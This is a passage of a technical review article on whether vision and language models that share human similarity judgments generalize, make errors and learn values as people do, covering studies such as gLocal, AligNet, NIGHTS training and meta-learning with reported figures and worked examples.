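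However, the method favors the models. The human data consist of categories and ratings without positions, so the distances in D have to come from a model's vectors. The clustering procedure, k-means, looks for groups that make exactly these distances small. Suppose a model places four items at 0, 1, 4 and 5 on a line, while people group the first with the third and the second with the fourth:

| Grouping | Information | D | L |
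|---|---|---|---|
| k-means: {0, 1} and {4, 5} | 1 bit | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| People: {0, 4} and {1, 5} | 1 bit | 4 | 5 |

Both groupings compress the items equally, but the human grouping scores worse because it doesn't follow the model's distances. If the distances came from people's similarity judgments instead, the human categories might score better. Repeating the analysis in a human concept space, such as the one for THINGS, would show whether people sacrifice efficiency for detail or just organize the items differently.

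## Testing whether agreement predicts humanlike generalization

A model that finds the same things alike as people do might be expected to extend what it learns to new cases as they do. Shepard's law makes this plausible, since people and pigeons generalize most between items that are close together in their psychological space. But discussions of the idea often merge three claims that need different evidence:

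- **Aligned models generalize more accurately.** Testing this takes new cases with correct answers, and a comparison between models that do equally well on familiar cases.
- **Aligned models generalize as people do.** This takes people's own answers to the new cases, including their mistakes. A model that gets everything right where people often go wrong is accurate but not humanlike.
- **Aligned models learn human values more readily.** This takes people's judgments of what is good or bad, and a model that has to learn them from a limited number of examples.

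### Why accuracy might follow a U-shaped curve

In *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) tested whether agreement with people predicts accuracy in few-shot learning, which means learning a new category from a handful of examples. Their theory predicts that models with very high or very low agreement should learn faster than models in between.

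The argument imagines a teacher who sees a new object and a student who does not. The teacher tells the student where the object belongs by answering triplet questions, such as whether it is closer to the dog than to the canoe. Each answer is worth one bit if the two share a concept space. If they don't, there is a probability ε that the student's space would give the opposite answer, which has the same effect as a transmission error. The useful information in each answer is then

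C = 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

and the number of answers the student needs grows in proportion to 1/C:

| Disagreement (ε) | Useful bits per answer | Answers per useful bit |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 1.9 |
| 30% | 0.12 | 8.4 |
| 50% | 0 | no number is enough |
| 70% | 0.12 | 8.4 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 1.9 |

On questions with two possible answers, a student who disagrees with the teacher 90% of the time can reverse every answer and learn as fast as one who disagrees 10% of the time. A student who disagrees 50% of the time can learn nothing from the answers.

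The results in the lower half of the table would be hard to get with a real model. Random vectors would disagree with people on about half of all triplets. A model would have to arrange objects in a systematically opposite way to disagree more often than that, and any system trained on its vectors would have to learn to correct for this.

### The test on 491 vision models

Sucholutsky and Griffiths compared 491 image models with more than 425,000 similarity judgments from about 1,200 people. To measure few-shot learning, they trained simple classifiers on each model's vectors for 1 to 80 examples of every category in CIFAR-100. They also looked at the models' accuracy on three difficult variants of ImageNet. ImageNet-A contains natural photographs that most ImageNet networks misclassify, ImageNet-R contains paintings, toys and other renditions, and ImageNet-Sketch contains black-and-white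 sketches.

The table gives the average accuracy of the five models that agreed with people most, the five closest to the average, and the five that agreed least, by Pearson correlation:

| Images | Highest agreement | Average agreement | Lowest agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 59.9% | 10.3% | 30.9% |
| ImageNet-R | 61.6% | 39.2% | 51.3% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 48.1% | 26.9% | 38.1% |

Few-shot learning followed the same pattern, with the most aligned models well ahead and the least aligned ones ahead of those in the middle.

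These averages cover only 15 of the 491 models and don't account for general ability. Ordinary ImageNet accuracy correlates at 0.81 to 0.86 with accuracy on the three variants, so a group of better classifiers would do better on all of them. Sucholutsky and Griffiths found a much weaker relation when they used every model and held ImageNet accuracy constant. To capture the U shape, they used each model's squared distance from the average alignment. This distance correlated at 0.11 to 0.24 with accuracy on the variants, so it explained 1% to 6% of the variation that ImageNet accuracy did not.

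The relation was stronger for few-shot learning, where alignment predicted about 20% of the variance when the classifiers had one example per category. It was weaker for pictures of clothing and weaker still for handwritten digits, which look less like the photographs people judged.

The results show a U shape, but they don't establish that the theory explains it. The theory puts the lowest point at 50% agreement on triplets, whereas the test measured distance from the average model. The two reference points are the same only if the average model agrees with people on about half of the triplets.

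Sucholutsky and Griffiths conclude that alignment is often sufficient for good generalization but not necessary. The most aligned models did best in every comparison, but the BEiT models, which were trained to fill in hidden parts of images, also learned well from few examples despite very low alignment. This may be partly because the classifiers, like linear probes, can reweight a model's vectors, so the vectors can be useful even if their unweighted similarities are unlike people's.

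However, a correlation does not establish that alignment is sufficient for better few-shot learning. Some training choices improved both, including first training on a larger version of ImageNet and learning from another model's outputs. These choices could have improved few-shot learning even if alignment had no effect on it.

### Brain activity, agreement among models and accuracy

Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization*, used brain scans instead of similarity judgments. They predicted the activity at each point in the brain from a model's vectors, then tested the predictions on photographs they had not used for fitting. Models whose vectors predicted brain activity better also had vectors more like those of the most accurate model, and scored higher on ImageNet, the study's measure of generalization.

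This appears to conflict with Muttenthaler and colleagues' finding that ImageNet accuracy hardly predicts odd-one-out accuracy, but predicting brain activity is a different test from matching people's choices. Yu and colleagues also focused on one family of networks, ConvNeXt, whose members differ mainly in size and training data.

Model size alone could account for much of their result. The logarithm of the number of parameters correlated at 0.95 with ImageNet accuracy, and at 0.51 and 0.62 with the two kinds of alignment. If accuracy and alignment were related only through size, the expected correlation between them would be the product of their correlations with size, which is 0.48 for one kind of alignment (0.95 × 0.51) and 0.59 for the other (0.95 × 0.62). Models with larger training sets also tended to score higher on all three measures.

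Yu and colleagues propose that the connection comes from local intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent directions in which an item's nearest neighbors spread out. Models with a lower local dimension did better on all three measures. But local dimension also fell as model size increased (a correlation of −0.76), so it may be another effect of scale.

### Predicting people's choices as they learn

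None of these accuracy scores can show whether a model generalizes as people do. To test this, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2023) taught people new rules and recorded every choice they made while learning them (*Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks*).

In the category task, 91 people gave pictures of THINGS objects as gifts to one of two dinosaurs, and found out after each choice whether it was correct. The correct dinosaur depended on a hidden rule based on one of three dimensions of the human concept space: how metallic, food-related or animal-related the object was. In the reward task, 82 people chose between two pictures, whose rewards depended on one of the same dimensions. No picture appeared twice, so people had to generalize to do better than chance, and they did better than chance within a few trials.

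The researchers simulated a person by training a simple learner on a network's vectors. For the eleventh picture in the category task, for example, they fitted a logistic regression to the vectors and correct answers for the first ten. This gave the probability that the eleventh picture belonged to each dinosaur. They then added that picture to the training data before predicting the twelfth. In the reward task, a linear regression predicted the reward for each picture, and the difference between the two predictions represented the learner's preference. The researchers used a further regression to test how well the learner's outputs predicted the person's choices, whether or not those choices were correct. They measured this with McFadden's R² on trials left out of the further regression.

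The researchers did this for 86 sets of vectors, and all but one predicted people's choices better than chance. CLIP models took the top seven places in the category task and the top six in the reward task.

Sixteen sets of vectors in the category task and seven in the reward task did better than the human concept space used to create the rules. So a good description of people's similarity judgments is not necessarily the best description of how they learn. People may have used information in the photographs that the space leaves out.

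Networks with higher odd-one-out accuracy on THINGS tended to fit people's learning better, with a correlation of 0.54, or 0.61 when the odd-one-out scores came from linear probes. Agreement on similarity therefore predicts humanlike learning to some extent. But these figures probably overstate the relationship, because both tests used the same pictures and the hidden rules came from the odd-one-out choices. The correlation was only 0.35 with a separate set of similarity ratings, and there was none with NIGHTS, the dataset of variations on one picture.

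In 2026, Demircan and colleagues tested four encoders on the same learning tasks before and after the further training that brought all four closer to human similarity judgments on THINGS. In the category task, the training improved predictions of people's choices for all four encoders. In the reward task, it improved predictions for DINOv3 and the masked autoencoder, but not clearly for SigLIP2 and CLIP.

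Both studies fitted a regression to the networks' vectors rather than training the networks themselves on the rule. The results therefore show whether a simple learner using those vectors would make humanlike choices, but not whether a network would make them if it were trained on the rule.

### Do models make the same mistakes?

Another way to test for humanlike generalization is to distort images until people begin to misidentify them, then see whether models fail on the same ones. The usual score is error consistency. It is a version of Cohen's kappa that compares how often two observers are both right or both wrong with how often this would happen by chance:

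κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

Suppose a person and two models each identify 80 of 100 images correctly. By chance, the person and a model would both be right on 64% of images and both wrong on 4%, so the expected agreement is 68%:

| | Both right | Both wrong | Only one right | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person and model A | 70 | 10 | 20 | 0.38 |
| Person and model B | 60 | 0 | 40 | −0.25 |

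Both models are as accurate as the person, but only model A tends to misclassify the same images as the person. A stricter score, misclassification agreement, measures how often a model and the person give the same wrong answer on images they both get wrong.

*LAION-C* (2025), a test with distorted images, reports error consistencies of 0.15 to 0.45 between models and people. People also differ from one another. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues, 2026) reports an error consistency of only about 0.39 between two people on an older set of distorted images.

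Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, compared models' errors with people's after grouping distortions by how much they reduced people's accuracy. This matters because error patterns depended more on how difficult the images were than on the kind of distortion. Models trained on images and text were the most consistently humanlike, across both moderate and severe distortions. Even so, no model came close to the agreement among people. (The paper contradicts itself on whether convolutional networks or image-only transformers do better on moderate distortions.)

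These studies compare errors, not similarity judgments. *How Aligned are Different Alignment Metrics?* (Ahlert, Klein and colleagues, 2024) compared many scores, including both kinds, for the same 42 vision models. Odd-one-out accuracy correlated more with how well a model predicted activity in V1, an early visual area of the brain, than with other measures of behavior such as error consistency. Ranking models by similarity judgments is therefore a poor substitute for ranking them by shared errors.

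*Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems* (2024) found a closer connection and reported that error consistency correlated at least moderately with measures of representation such as CKA. Both results could be right, because CKA is computed from systems' vectors, while Ahlert and colleagues used people's odd-one-out choices.

### Learning human values

In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (2023), Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths tested whether humanlike similarity judgments help a system learn what people value. They wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper or paying for coffee at a café. One group of people rated how similar the actions were. Other people rated each action from 0 to 100 on one of ten qualities, including morality, honesty and fairness.

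A simple program then had to learn these ratings by trial and error. In each of 1,000 rounds, it chose one of ten available actions and received a reward based on people's average rating of that action. Its only initial information about the actions was a table of their similarities from a language model. It learned from 25 of the actions, and the researchers then tested it on the other 25 without further feedback.

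The similarities between old and new actions matter most for this test. In the simplest case that Wynn and colleagues analyze, the program has learned about two actions and has to predict the score of a third:

prediction = s × (y₁ + y₂) / (1 + t)

Here y₁ and y₂ are the known scores, s is the new action's similarity to each known one, and t is the similarity between the known ones. Suppose both known actions score −40 relative to neutral, with s = 0.8 and t = 0.6. The prediction is 0.8 × (−80)/1.6, or −40. If the program's s is 0.3 too low, it predicts −25 and underestimates how bad the new action is. If its t is 0.3 too low instead, it predicts −49, a smaller error.

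For nine of the ten qualities, more humanlike similarity tables from the 20 language models were associated with better choices among new actions. The correlations between alignment and average reward ranged from 0.23 for enjoyability to 0.63 for morality. When the researchers measured alignment only on the similarities between old and new actions, the correlation for morality rose to 0.77. For the tenth quality, difficulty, alignment did not help with new actions. Wynn and colleagues suggest that difficulty depends too much on the individual.

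A correlation across 20 models doesn't show what caused the improvement, so the researchers also changed the similarities directly. They took a language model's table of similarities and moved the numbers step by step toward people's, leaving the rest of the program unchanged. Performance improved for every model they tried. At least for this program, then, more humanlike similarities cause better learning of human values.

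Humanlike similarities don't help with everything. As a control, the researchers made a similarity table based only on the length of each description. On new actions, a program using this table chose immoral ones in about 438 of 1,000 rounds, compared with 18 for a program using people's similarities. But when the reward was the length of the description, the length table gave better results during learning than people's similarities did.

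The benefit may depend on which kind of similarity people judged. People may rate two thefts as similar partly because both are wrong. If so, their ratings already contain some of the values the model has to learn. The result therefore doesn't show that matching people's similarity judgments about objects such as dogs and canoes would help a model learn right from wrong.

The effect was also much weaker when language models chose the actions themselves. Across nine chat models, the correlation between alignment and average reward was only 0.1. Most of the models averaged less than one immoral choice, so alignment could make little difference. Even if a model can predict which actions people approve of, it may not act accordingly when it has other goals.

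*Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) examines how training a language model on one value affects its other values. The researchers trained separate copies of four models, each copy on one of 49 values from the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. They then measured how far each copy had moved toward or away from 66 values. To predict these changes, they compared the models' internal representations of the values before training.

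The best similarity measure based on activations correlated at 0.45 with the actual changes, out of a possible maximum of about 0.89, while similarity between written descriptions of the values correlated at only 0.05. This supports a version of Shepard's idea for AI models, because the effects of training on one value spread more to values that the model represents as similar. But Liu and colleagues did not ask people how similar the values are, so we can't tell from their study whether the effects spread in a humanlike way.

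### Holding data and size constant

Most evidence for the claims about accuracy and humanlike learning consists of correlations across models. Models that agree more with people also tend to differ from other models in training data, size and objective, any of which could improve generalization directly.

In the learning tasks, models whose vectors were closer to the human concept space predicted people's learning better, with a correlation of 0.67. But model size (0.48) and the number of training images (0.52) also correlated with how well a model predicted learning. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues therefore looked at networks of matching sizes trained on the same 15 million captioned images, some with CLIP's objective and others with SimCLR's, which ignores the captions.

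In this comparison, the SimCLR networks were closer to the human concept space, but the CLIP networks predicted people's choices better at every size. So the correlation of 0.67 doesn't show that moving a network closer to the human space will reliably make its learning more humanlike. The control is imperfect because the CLIP networks used information from captions and the SimCLR networks did not.

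Chang Ortega and colleagues controlled the comparison more tightly. They trained one kind of network with different mixtures of two objectives, labeling images correctly and modeling what images look like, and kept the architecture, size and data the same. Networks trained on both objectives matched people best, both in judging which of two distorted image patches was more similar to a reference and in error consistency. A single change in training can thus improve agreement on both similarity and errors without either improvement causing the other. To find out whether a model's similarities affect its generalization, researchers have to change the similarities and see whether generalization changes too, as Wynn and colleagues did with their simple program.

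### The same similarities, a different rule

Even a perfect match on similarity leaves open how a model will extend a new rule. Suppose people and two models all place four objects at these positions:

| Object | Animal | Large |
|---|---|---|
| horse | 1 | 1 |
| mouse | 1 | 0 |
| wardrobe | 0 | 1 |
| thimble | 0 | 0 |

Every distance is the same for all of them, so both models get a perfect score from RSA or Procrustes analysis. Now they all learn that a horse belongs to a new category and a thimble does not. The distances give no reason to include or exclude the mouse or the wardrobe, because each is at distance 1 from both the horse and the thimble.

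Something else must determine how each model generalizes, such as what it has learned about which dimensions new categories usually depend on. If model A expects categories to follow kind, it includes the mouse and leaves out the wardrobe. If model B expects them to follow size, it does the opposite. If people go by kind, model A agrees with them on both new objects and model B on neither. In Nosofsky's terms, the models have the same map but weight its dimensions differently when they learn.

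Two models can also differ in how far they extend a rule. If the constant k in Shepard's formula is 2 for one model and 6 for another, a warning about one mushroom carries over to a mushroom at distance 4 with a strength of 0.14 in the first model and 0.51 in the second. The models could still have identical similarity tables, so the difference would appear only after both had learned the warning and been tested on the new mushroom.

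## Training models toward human similarity and testing what changes

Training a model toward human similarity judgments lets researchers compare the same network before and after. If the network then learns new categories better, its size and original training can't explain the change, as they could in a comparison between different models.

When a network improves after training on human similarity judgments, the additional training itself might explain some of the improvement. Besides the judgments, the network gets more images, more practice and sometimes information from a stronger model. A convincing experiment therefore needs a control that removes the human judgments and keeps everything else. Suppose a network's accuracy on a new task rises from 40% to 52% after training with human judgments, and from 40% to 49% after the same training with another AI model's judgments. The human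 judgments then account for only 3 of the 12 points.

### A linear transform fitted to human choices

The simplest intervention is to fit a linear probe to human choices and then use the transformed vectors for other tasks. In *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments*, Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023) fitted such a probe to the THINGS choices and left the networks unchanged.

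They tested the new vectors on few-shot learning with five examples per category, and on anomaly detection. In anomaly detection, a program has images of one category, such as cats, and scores each new image by its distance from the nearest one. The result is the probability that an image from another category gets a higher anomaly score than a new cat image, so random guessing gives 50%.

The table shows averages over several datasets for three CLIP models. It also includes gLocal, a second transform that the researchers designed after seeing the problems with the plain one:

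| CLIP model | Test | Original | Plain transform | gLocal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RN50 | THINGS choices | 52.8% | 59.9% | 59.9% |
| | Few-shot learning | 53.1% | 41.2% | 55.0% |
| | Anomaly detection | 89.7% | 90.8% | 91.5% |
| ViT-L, OpenAI's data | THINGS choices | 46.7% | 60.1% | 60.1% |
| | Few-shot learning | 67.7% | 47.6% | 69.9% |
| | Anomaly detection | 90.2% | 92.8% | 95.2% |
| ViT-L, LAION-2B data | THINGS choices | 47.5% | 60.5% | 60.4% |
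| | Few-shot learning | 71.1% | 50.7% | 72.3% |
| | Anomaly detection | 94.8% | 93.1% | 96.7% |

The plain transform raised agreement with people by 7 to 13 points but lowered few-shot accuracy by 12 to 20 points. Increasing a model's agreement with people can therefore make it much worse at learning from a few examples.

The damage occurs because the three objects in a THINGS triplet usually belong to different categories, so predicting people's choices mostly requires broad distinctions. Suppose the first entry of a vector separates animals from other things, and the second separates tabby cats from Siamese cats. A tabby is at (1, 1) and a Siamese at (1, −1), so their cosine is 0. The second entry doesn't help predict the choice in a triplet of a cat, a boat and a spoon, so the penalty on large weights pushes the transform to shrink it. If the transform multiplies that entry by 0.1, the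 cosine rises to 0.98 and the two breeds become hard to tell apart. In a large CLIP model, only 12.2% of ImageNet test images kept the same nearest neighbor after the plain transform.

### gLocal: changing the broad structure and keeping the details

The gLocal transform (for "global" and "local") also multiplies every vector by a matrix W, but chooses the matrix to minimize

(1 − α) L_global + α L_local + λ‖W − cI‖²

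L_global is the usual penalty for giving people's choices a low probability. L_local measures how much the transform changes each ImageNet image's similarities to the others, and α sets the balance between the two. The last term pulls W toward cI, a matrix that multiplies every entry by the same number c and so leaves all cosines unchanged, whereas the plain transform's penalty pulls W toward zero.

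L_local mainly preserves an image's similarities to its close neighbors. The program divides the image's cosines with other images by a temperature and converts them into probabilities with a softmax. With a temperature of 0.1, cosines of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 become probabilities of 0.73, 0.27 and 0.002. Moving the third image hardly affects the penalty, but swapping the first two changes it more.

In the same large CLIP model, 76.3% of images kept their nearest neighbor under gLocal. gLocal produced almost as much agreement with people as the plain transform did, and it raised few-shot accuracy by 1 to 2 points and anomaly detection performance by 2 to 5 points.

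Gains on broad categories were larger than these averages. Entity-13 tests 13 broad categories, using different subcategories for the training examples and the test images, so a program might learn from some kinds of animal and be tested on others. The CLIP model trained on OpenAI's data improved from 65.3% to 71.9% on this test, but only from 72.2% to 73.0% on the 100 narrower categories of CIFAR-100. The LAION-2B model got slightly worse on CIFAR-100 and on a test of textures. The biggest improvement was in anomaly detection on a version of CIFAR-100 with different subcategories in training and testing, where the model trained on OpenAI's data rose from 73.7% to 87.1%.

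Networks trained only on ImageNet improved on Entity-13 and a similar test, but hardly at all on the other few-shot tests or on anomaly detection. Muttenthaler and colleagues suspect that these networks' vectors lack some of the concepts people use. A linear transform can give more weight to concepts already in the vectors but can't add missing ones.

As a control, the researchers fitted gLocal to altered triplets in which every choice differed from the human one. This either left the vectors unchanged or made performance on the other tasks much worse, so the benefit does not come from refitting alone. But because deliberately wrong answers are an easy comparison to beat, the control doesn't show that human judgments work better than another source of broad categories, such as a dictionary's hierarchy of nouns.

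### AligNet: a teacher that imitates people

Researchers have to change a network itself to give it new concepts, and the THINGS choices are poor training data for this. When Muttenthaler and colleagues trained two networks directly on the choices, accuracy in learning ImageNet categories from one example was almost always lower than before the training. The networks overfitted because the choices cover only 1,854 photographs.

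AligNet, published in *Nature* in 2025, uses the human choices to produce a much larger set of artificial ones:

1. **Fit a teacher.** The researchers fitted a linear transform to the vectors of a large image–caption model, SigLIP-So400m. They used VICE to estimate the probability of each possible answer, so that the teacher would also learn how uncertain people are. The teacher's accuracy on THINGS rose from 44.2% to 61.7%.
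2. **Generate triplets.** They sorted about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs into clusters by the teacher's vectors, then drew 10 million triplets, each with two images from one cluster and one from another. The teacher gave a probability for each possible odd one out.
3. **Train the students.** They trained other networks, the students, to give the same probabilities, with a penalty for moving far from their original weights.

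For each triplet, the student's error is Σ p log(p/q), where p is the teacher's probability for an answer and q is the student's. The error is 0 when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. If the teacher gives 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the student gives 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the error is 0.20.

The researchers also trained students with a teacher that had not been fitted to human choices. This control keeps the photographs, the method of choosing triplets and the teacher's other knowledge. The table shows accuracy on THINGS, where the ceiling is about 67%:

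| Student | Original | Teacher without human choices | Linear transform only | AligNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B (ImageNet labels) | 34.9% | 47.5% | 45.5% | 60.5% |
| DINOv1 (images only) | 46.8% | 47.9% | 56.8% | 60.6% |
| DINOv2 (images only) | 51.2% | 49.5% | 60.5% | 62.1% |
| CapPa (writing captions) | 40.6% | 47.0% | 61.0% | 62.1% |
| SigLIP-B (images and captions) | 43.2% | 46.4% | 61.5% | 62.5% |

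About half of ViT-B's gain came from what the teacher had learned apart from the human choices. All of DINOv2's gain depended on those choices, since the control slightly lowered its agreement with people. A linear transform was nearly enough for the last three networks but not for ViT-B, which fits the suspicion that ImageNet classifiers lack some human concepts. ViT-B's original vectors placed lizards near plants and fruit of similar color and texture, and AligNet moved them closer to other animals.

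Agreement also improved on new photographs. On the broad triplets in *Levels*, AligNet students matched the majority's choice 66% to 69% of the time, compared with 35% to 57% before. An individual participant matched the majority of the others 62% of the time. A model can exceed this figure because it learns the typical answer, while each person also has their own preferences. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model prompted with the same triplets, scored 61%. AligNet also made the students' uncertainty more humanlike. On broad triplets, the correlation between that uncertainty and people's response times rose from near zero to between 0.4 and 0.5.

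#### How much did the human choices help with other tasks?

With one example per category, AligNet improved accuracy in 32 of 40 combinations of network and dataset. DINOv2's accuracy at recognizing pet breeds rose to 2.7 times its original level. Accuracy on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that most networks misclassify, rose by 5.6 points on average and by up to 9.5. All the students also improved on the four BREEDS tests, which include Entity-13 and use different subcategories for training and testing.

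Muttenthaler and colleagues attribute the one-shot improvement largely to the teacher and the training method. Students of a teacher trained without human choices improved almost as much. The human choices added a small but statistically significant gain, which appeared in 80 of 110 comparisons.

For BREEDS, the evidence that human choices mattered is less direct. Some students did better than the teacher on one of the tests, so they can't simply have copied its ability. However, the BREEDS categories and the AligNet photographs both come from ImageNet. If a classifier is trained on Dalmatians and tested on poodles, AligNet may already have taught the network to place poodles near Dalmatians. The improvement therefore doesn't show how well the network would handle animals missing from AligNet's photographs.

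### Training on how alike two pictures look

THINGS mostly captures similarity between kinds of object, while NIGHTS captures similarity between pictures with roughly the same content. In *DreamSim*, Fu, Tamir and colleagues (2023) used NIGHTS to train a measure of how alike two images look. *Learning New Dimensions of Human Visual Similarity using Synthetic Data*, another version of this work, reports that the measure depends heavily on foreground objects but also responds to color and layout. The measure also works well on real photographs, although NIGHTS contains only computer-generated images.

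Sundaram, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *When Does Perceptual Alignment Benefit Vision Representations?*, asked whether training on NIGHTS also improves networks at other tasks. For each triplet, they penalized a network unless it placed the variation that people chose closer to the reference than the other variation by at least 0.05. If the chosen variation is 0.28 from the reference and the other is 0.30, the gap of 0.02 is 0.03 short, so the penalty is 0.03.

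Training on NIGHTS improved most results:

| Task | Comparisons improved |
|---|---|
| Counting objects | 35 of 36 |
| Estimating depth | 27 of 36 |
| Dividing an image into its parts | 16 of 20 |

The trained networks were also better at finding example images to help another model classify a new one, even for medical images and scenes from computer games.

The training helped less, or did harm, where a network was already strong. All four cases in which it failed to improve how well a network divided up images involved DINOv2, on datasets already included in that network's original training. Sundaram and colleagues also found that the training could lower performance on some tests with natural photographs.

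Counting may have improved so much because many NIGHTS triplets vary the number of objects, so people's choices contain information about number. The content of the judgments affects which tasks improve. NIGHTS helped more with these tasks than judgments of distorted image patches or the THINGS choices did, but THINGS is more useful for grouping objects into broad categories.

The studies above all start with a trained network. *Beginning with You* (2025) instead trains a CLIP image encoder on NIGHTS for 32 passes before introducing any captions.

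### Supervising models with brain activity

Researchers can use brain recordings to teach a model human similarities without asking anyone to judge them. Chen, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision*, used brain scans of people looking at pictures of objects from 150 categories. Their program represents the objects as two networks of points linked by similarity, one for the brain and one for the model. It alternates between finding the best match between the networks and adjusting the model's vectors to make the networks more alike. They then tested the model on 50 other categories.

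Accuracy on the THINGS choices rose from 43.7% to 49.9%, even though the training involved no odd-one-out task. Training on the choices themselves usually gives a larger gain.

The model also became better at broad categories. CLIP's accuracy at separating living from nonliving things after one example of each rose by an average of 20.5%, a larger gain than the researchers got from using a network nearly five times larger. Enlarging DINOv2 from 22 million to 304 million parameters raised its one-shot accuracy on specific objects from 74.9% to 85.9%, but lowered it from 54.4% to 52.8% on broader categories such as birds and clothing. Increasing a model's size doesn't seem to be enough to make it group things as people do.

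The division between living and nonliving things was also the clearest in the brain data, so the living–nonliving test measures what the training taught most directly. Repeating the training with the scans assigned to the wrong objects would show how much of the gain depends on the brain data.

*Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain* (2025) reports that models trained to match human similarity judgments make it easier to identify from brain signals which image a person is seeing.

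### Learning to learn, without human judgments

All of these methods build human data into the model. They can't explain why people's concepts have this structure, since children don't learn concepts from a table of similarities. Demircan and colleagues propose that the structure comes from having to learn new tasks quickly. A painter may group an apple with things of the same color, while a hungry person may group it with other food, so a useful representation has to make many groupings easy to learn.

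They tested this with meta-learning, in which a model practices on many small tasks and learns each one from a few examples. To create the tasks, they used a sparse autoencoder, a program that separates a network's activations into thousands of simpler components. Components from a late layer of CLIP respond to things such as small animals or fabric items. Each component defined one task, in which an image belonged to the category if it activated the component. This gave 7,251 training tasks.

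In each round, the program picked a task at random and showed the model a sequence of 120 images, about half of them in the category. The model predicted whether each image belonged to the category and how strongly the component responded to it, then received the answer before the next image. It had to infer the category, such as small animals, from the earlier answers.

The four image encoders stayed fixed. The model learned a linear transformation of their vectors, followed by a small network that used the sequence of answers. To compare the model with people, Demircan and colleagues kept only the transformation and applied it to each image separately. Unlike a linear probe, this transformation is not fitted to human choices.

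To compare the vectors before and after training, they estimated the probability that the new ones were the better account of people's choices, where 0.5 means no evidence either way:

| Encoder | THINGS choices | Category learning | Reward learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP2 | above 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.55 |
| Masked autoencoder | above 0.99 | above 0.99 | at least 0.99 |
| DINOv3 | above 0.99 | above 0.99 | at least 0.99 |
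| CLIP | above 0.99 | above 0.99 | 0.51 |

Predictions of reward learning improved for only two encoders, perhaps because the training tasks mainly involve judging whether an image belongs to a category, not which of two images has more of a property.

#### The multitask control

The transformation might have improved simply because it learned about thousands of meaningful categories. To test this, Demircan and colleagues trained a multitask model on the same images, tasks and answers, but gave each task its own output, so the model never had to infer the rule from earlier answers.

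Meta-learning predicted people's behavior better than ordinary multitask training in most comparisons. The exceptions were the masked autoencoder and CLIP on single-category triplets in *Levels*, and the masked autoencoder and SigLIP2 in reward learning. In reward learning, only DINOv3's gain can be credited to learning to learn, since the masked autoencoder did about as well with multitask training. Exposure to the categories, extra images and an added linear layer can't explain the whole benefit of meta-learning, because the multitask model had all three.

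The control tasks still reflect human influence because they came from CLIP, which learned from captions that people wrote. "Without human data" here means without similarity judgments or brain scans. But CLIP's own vectors also became more humanlike, even though the tasks came from the same layer of the same network. In that case, at least, the training can't have worked by adding knowledge from another model.

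The choice of tasks mattered too. Training was generally less effective with tasks based on CLIP's raw activations, or on components from an earlier layer that respond to textures and parts of objects. Demircan and colleagues conclude that the tasks have to involve separate, high-level concepts. However, these alternatives had only 768 and 499 training tasks, which may have contributed to the worse results.

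Meta-learning also improved predictions of three people's brain activity in all seven high-level visual regions tested, and it did better than multitask training in every region. The kind of task made no consistent difference to these predictions.

*Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) reports another way to increase agreement, one that uses no human similarity judgments. The researchers trained networks from scratch to sort ImageNet photographs into 2 to 64 very broad classes, derived automatically from other networks or from raw pixels. These networks agreed with the THINGS judgments better than any others in the comparison. Together with the gLocal and AligNet results, this suggests that ordinary training neglects broad categories and that using human judgments is only one way to correct the problem.

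### Did the benefits reach unrelated tasks?

The benefits were clearest on tasks that also depend on broad categories, and much weaker elsewhere. AligNet changed agreement with people on distorted image patches by less than 2 points in either direction. It brought student models closer to people's similarity ratings for animals and cars, but made no clear difference for fruit, vegetables and furniture. Muttenthaler and colleagues suspect that THINGS has fewer examples of these last three categories.

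Average accuracy rose by 1.8 points on blurred or noisy photographs and by 1.4 on drawings and sculptures, but the SigLIP students got slightly worse at both. SigLIP2, which was already a stronger network, gained little or lost accuracy on the altered versions of ImageNet. As with DINOv2 and NIGHTS, the training helps less and can do more harm when a network already performs well.

These tests measure accuracy, not whether models generalize as people do. The learning tasks Demircan and colleagues used do compare models with people, but the tasks use the same pictures and dimensions as the THINGS judgments, so they can't show whether the benefit extends to unrelated tasks.

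A network can match human similarity judgments well and still lag in other abilities. In the AligNet study, one student network that started from random weights and learned only from the teacher's triplets agreed with people on THINGS almost as well as the other students did. But given one example per category, it correctly classified only about 27% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 56% for a SigLIP student of the same size.
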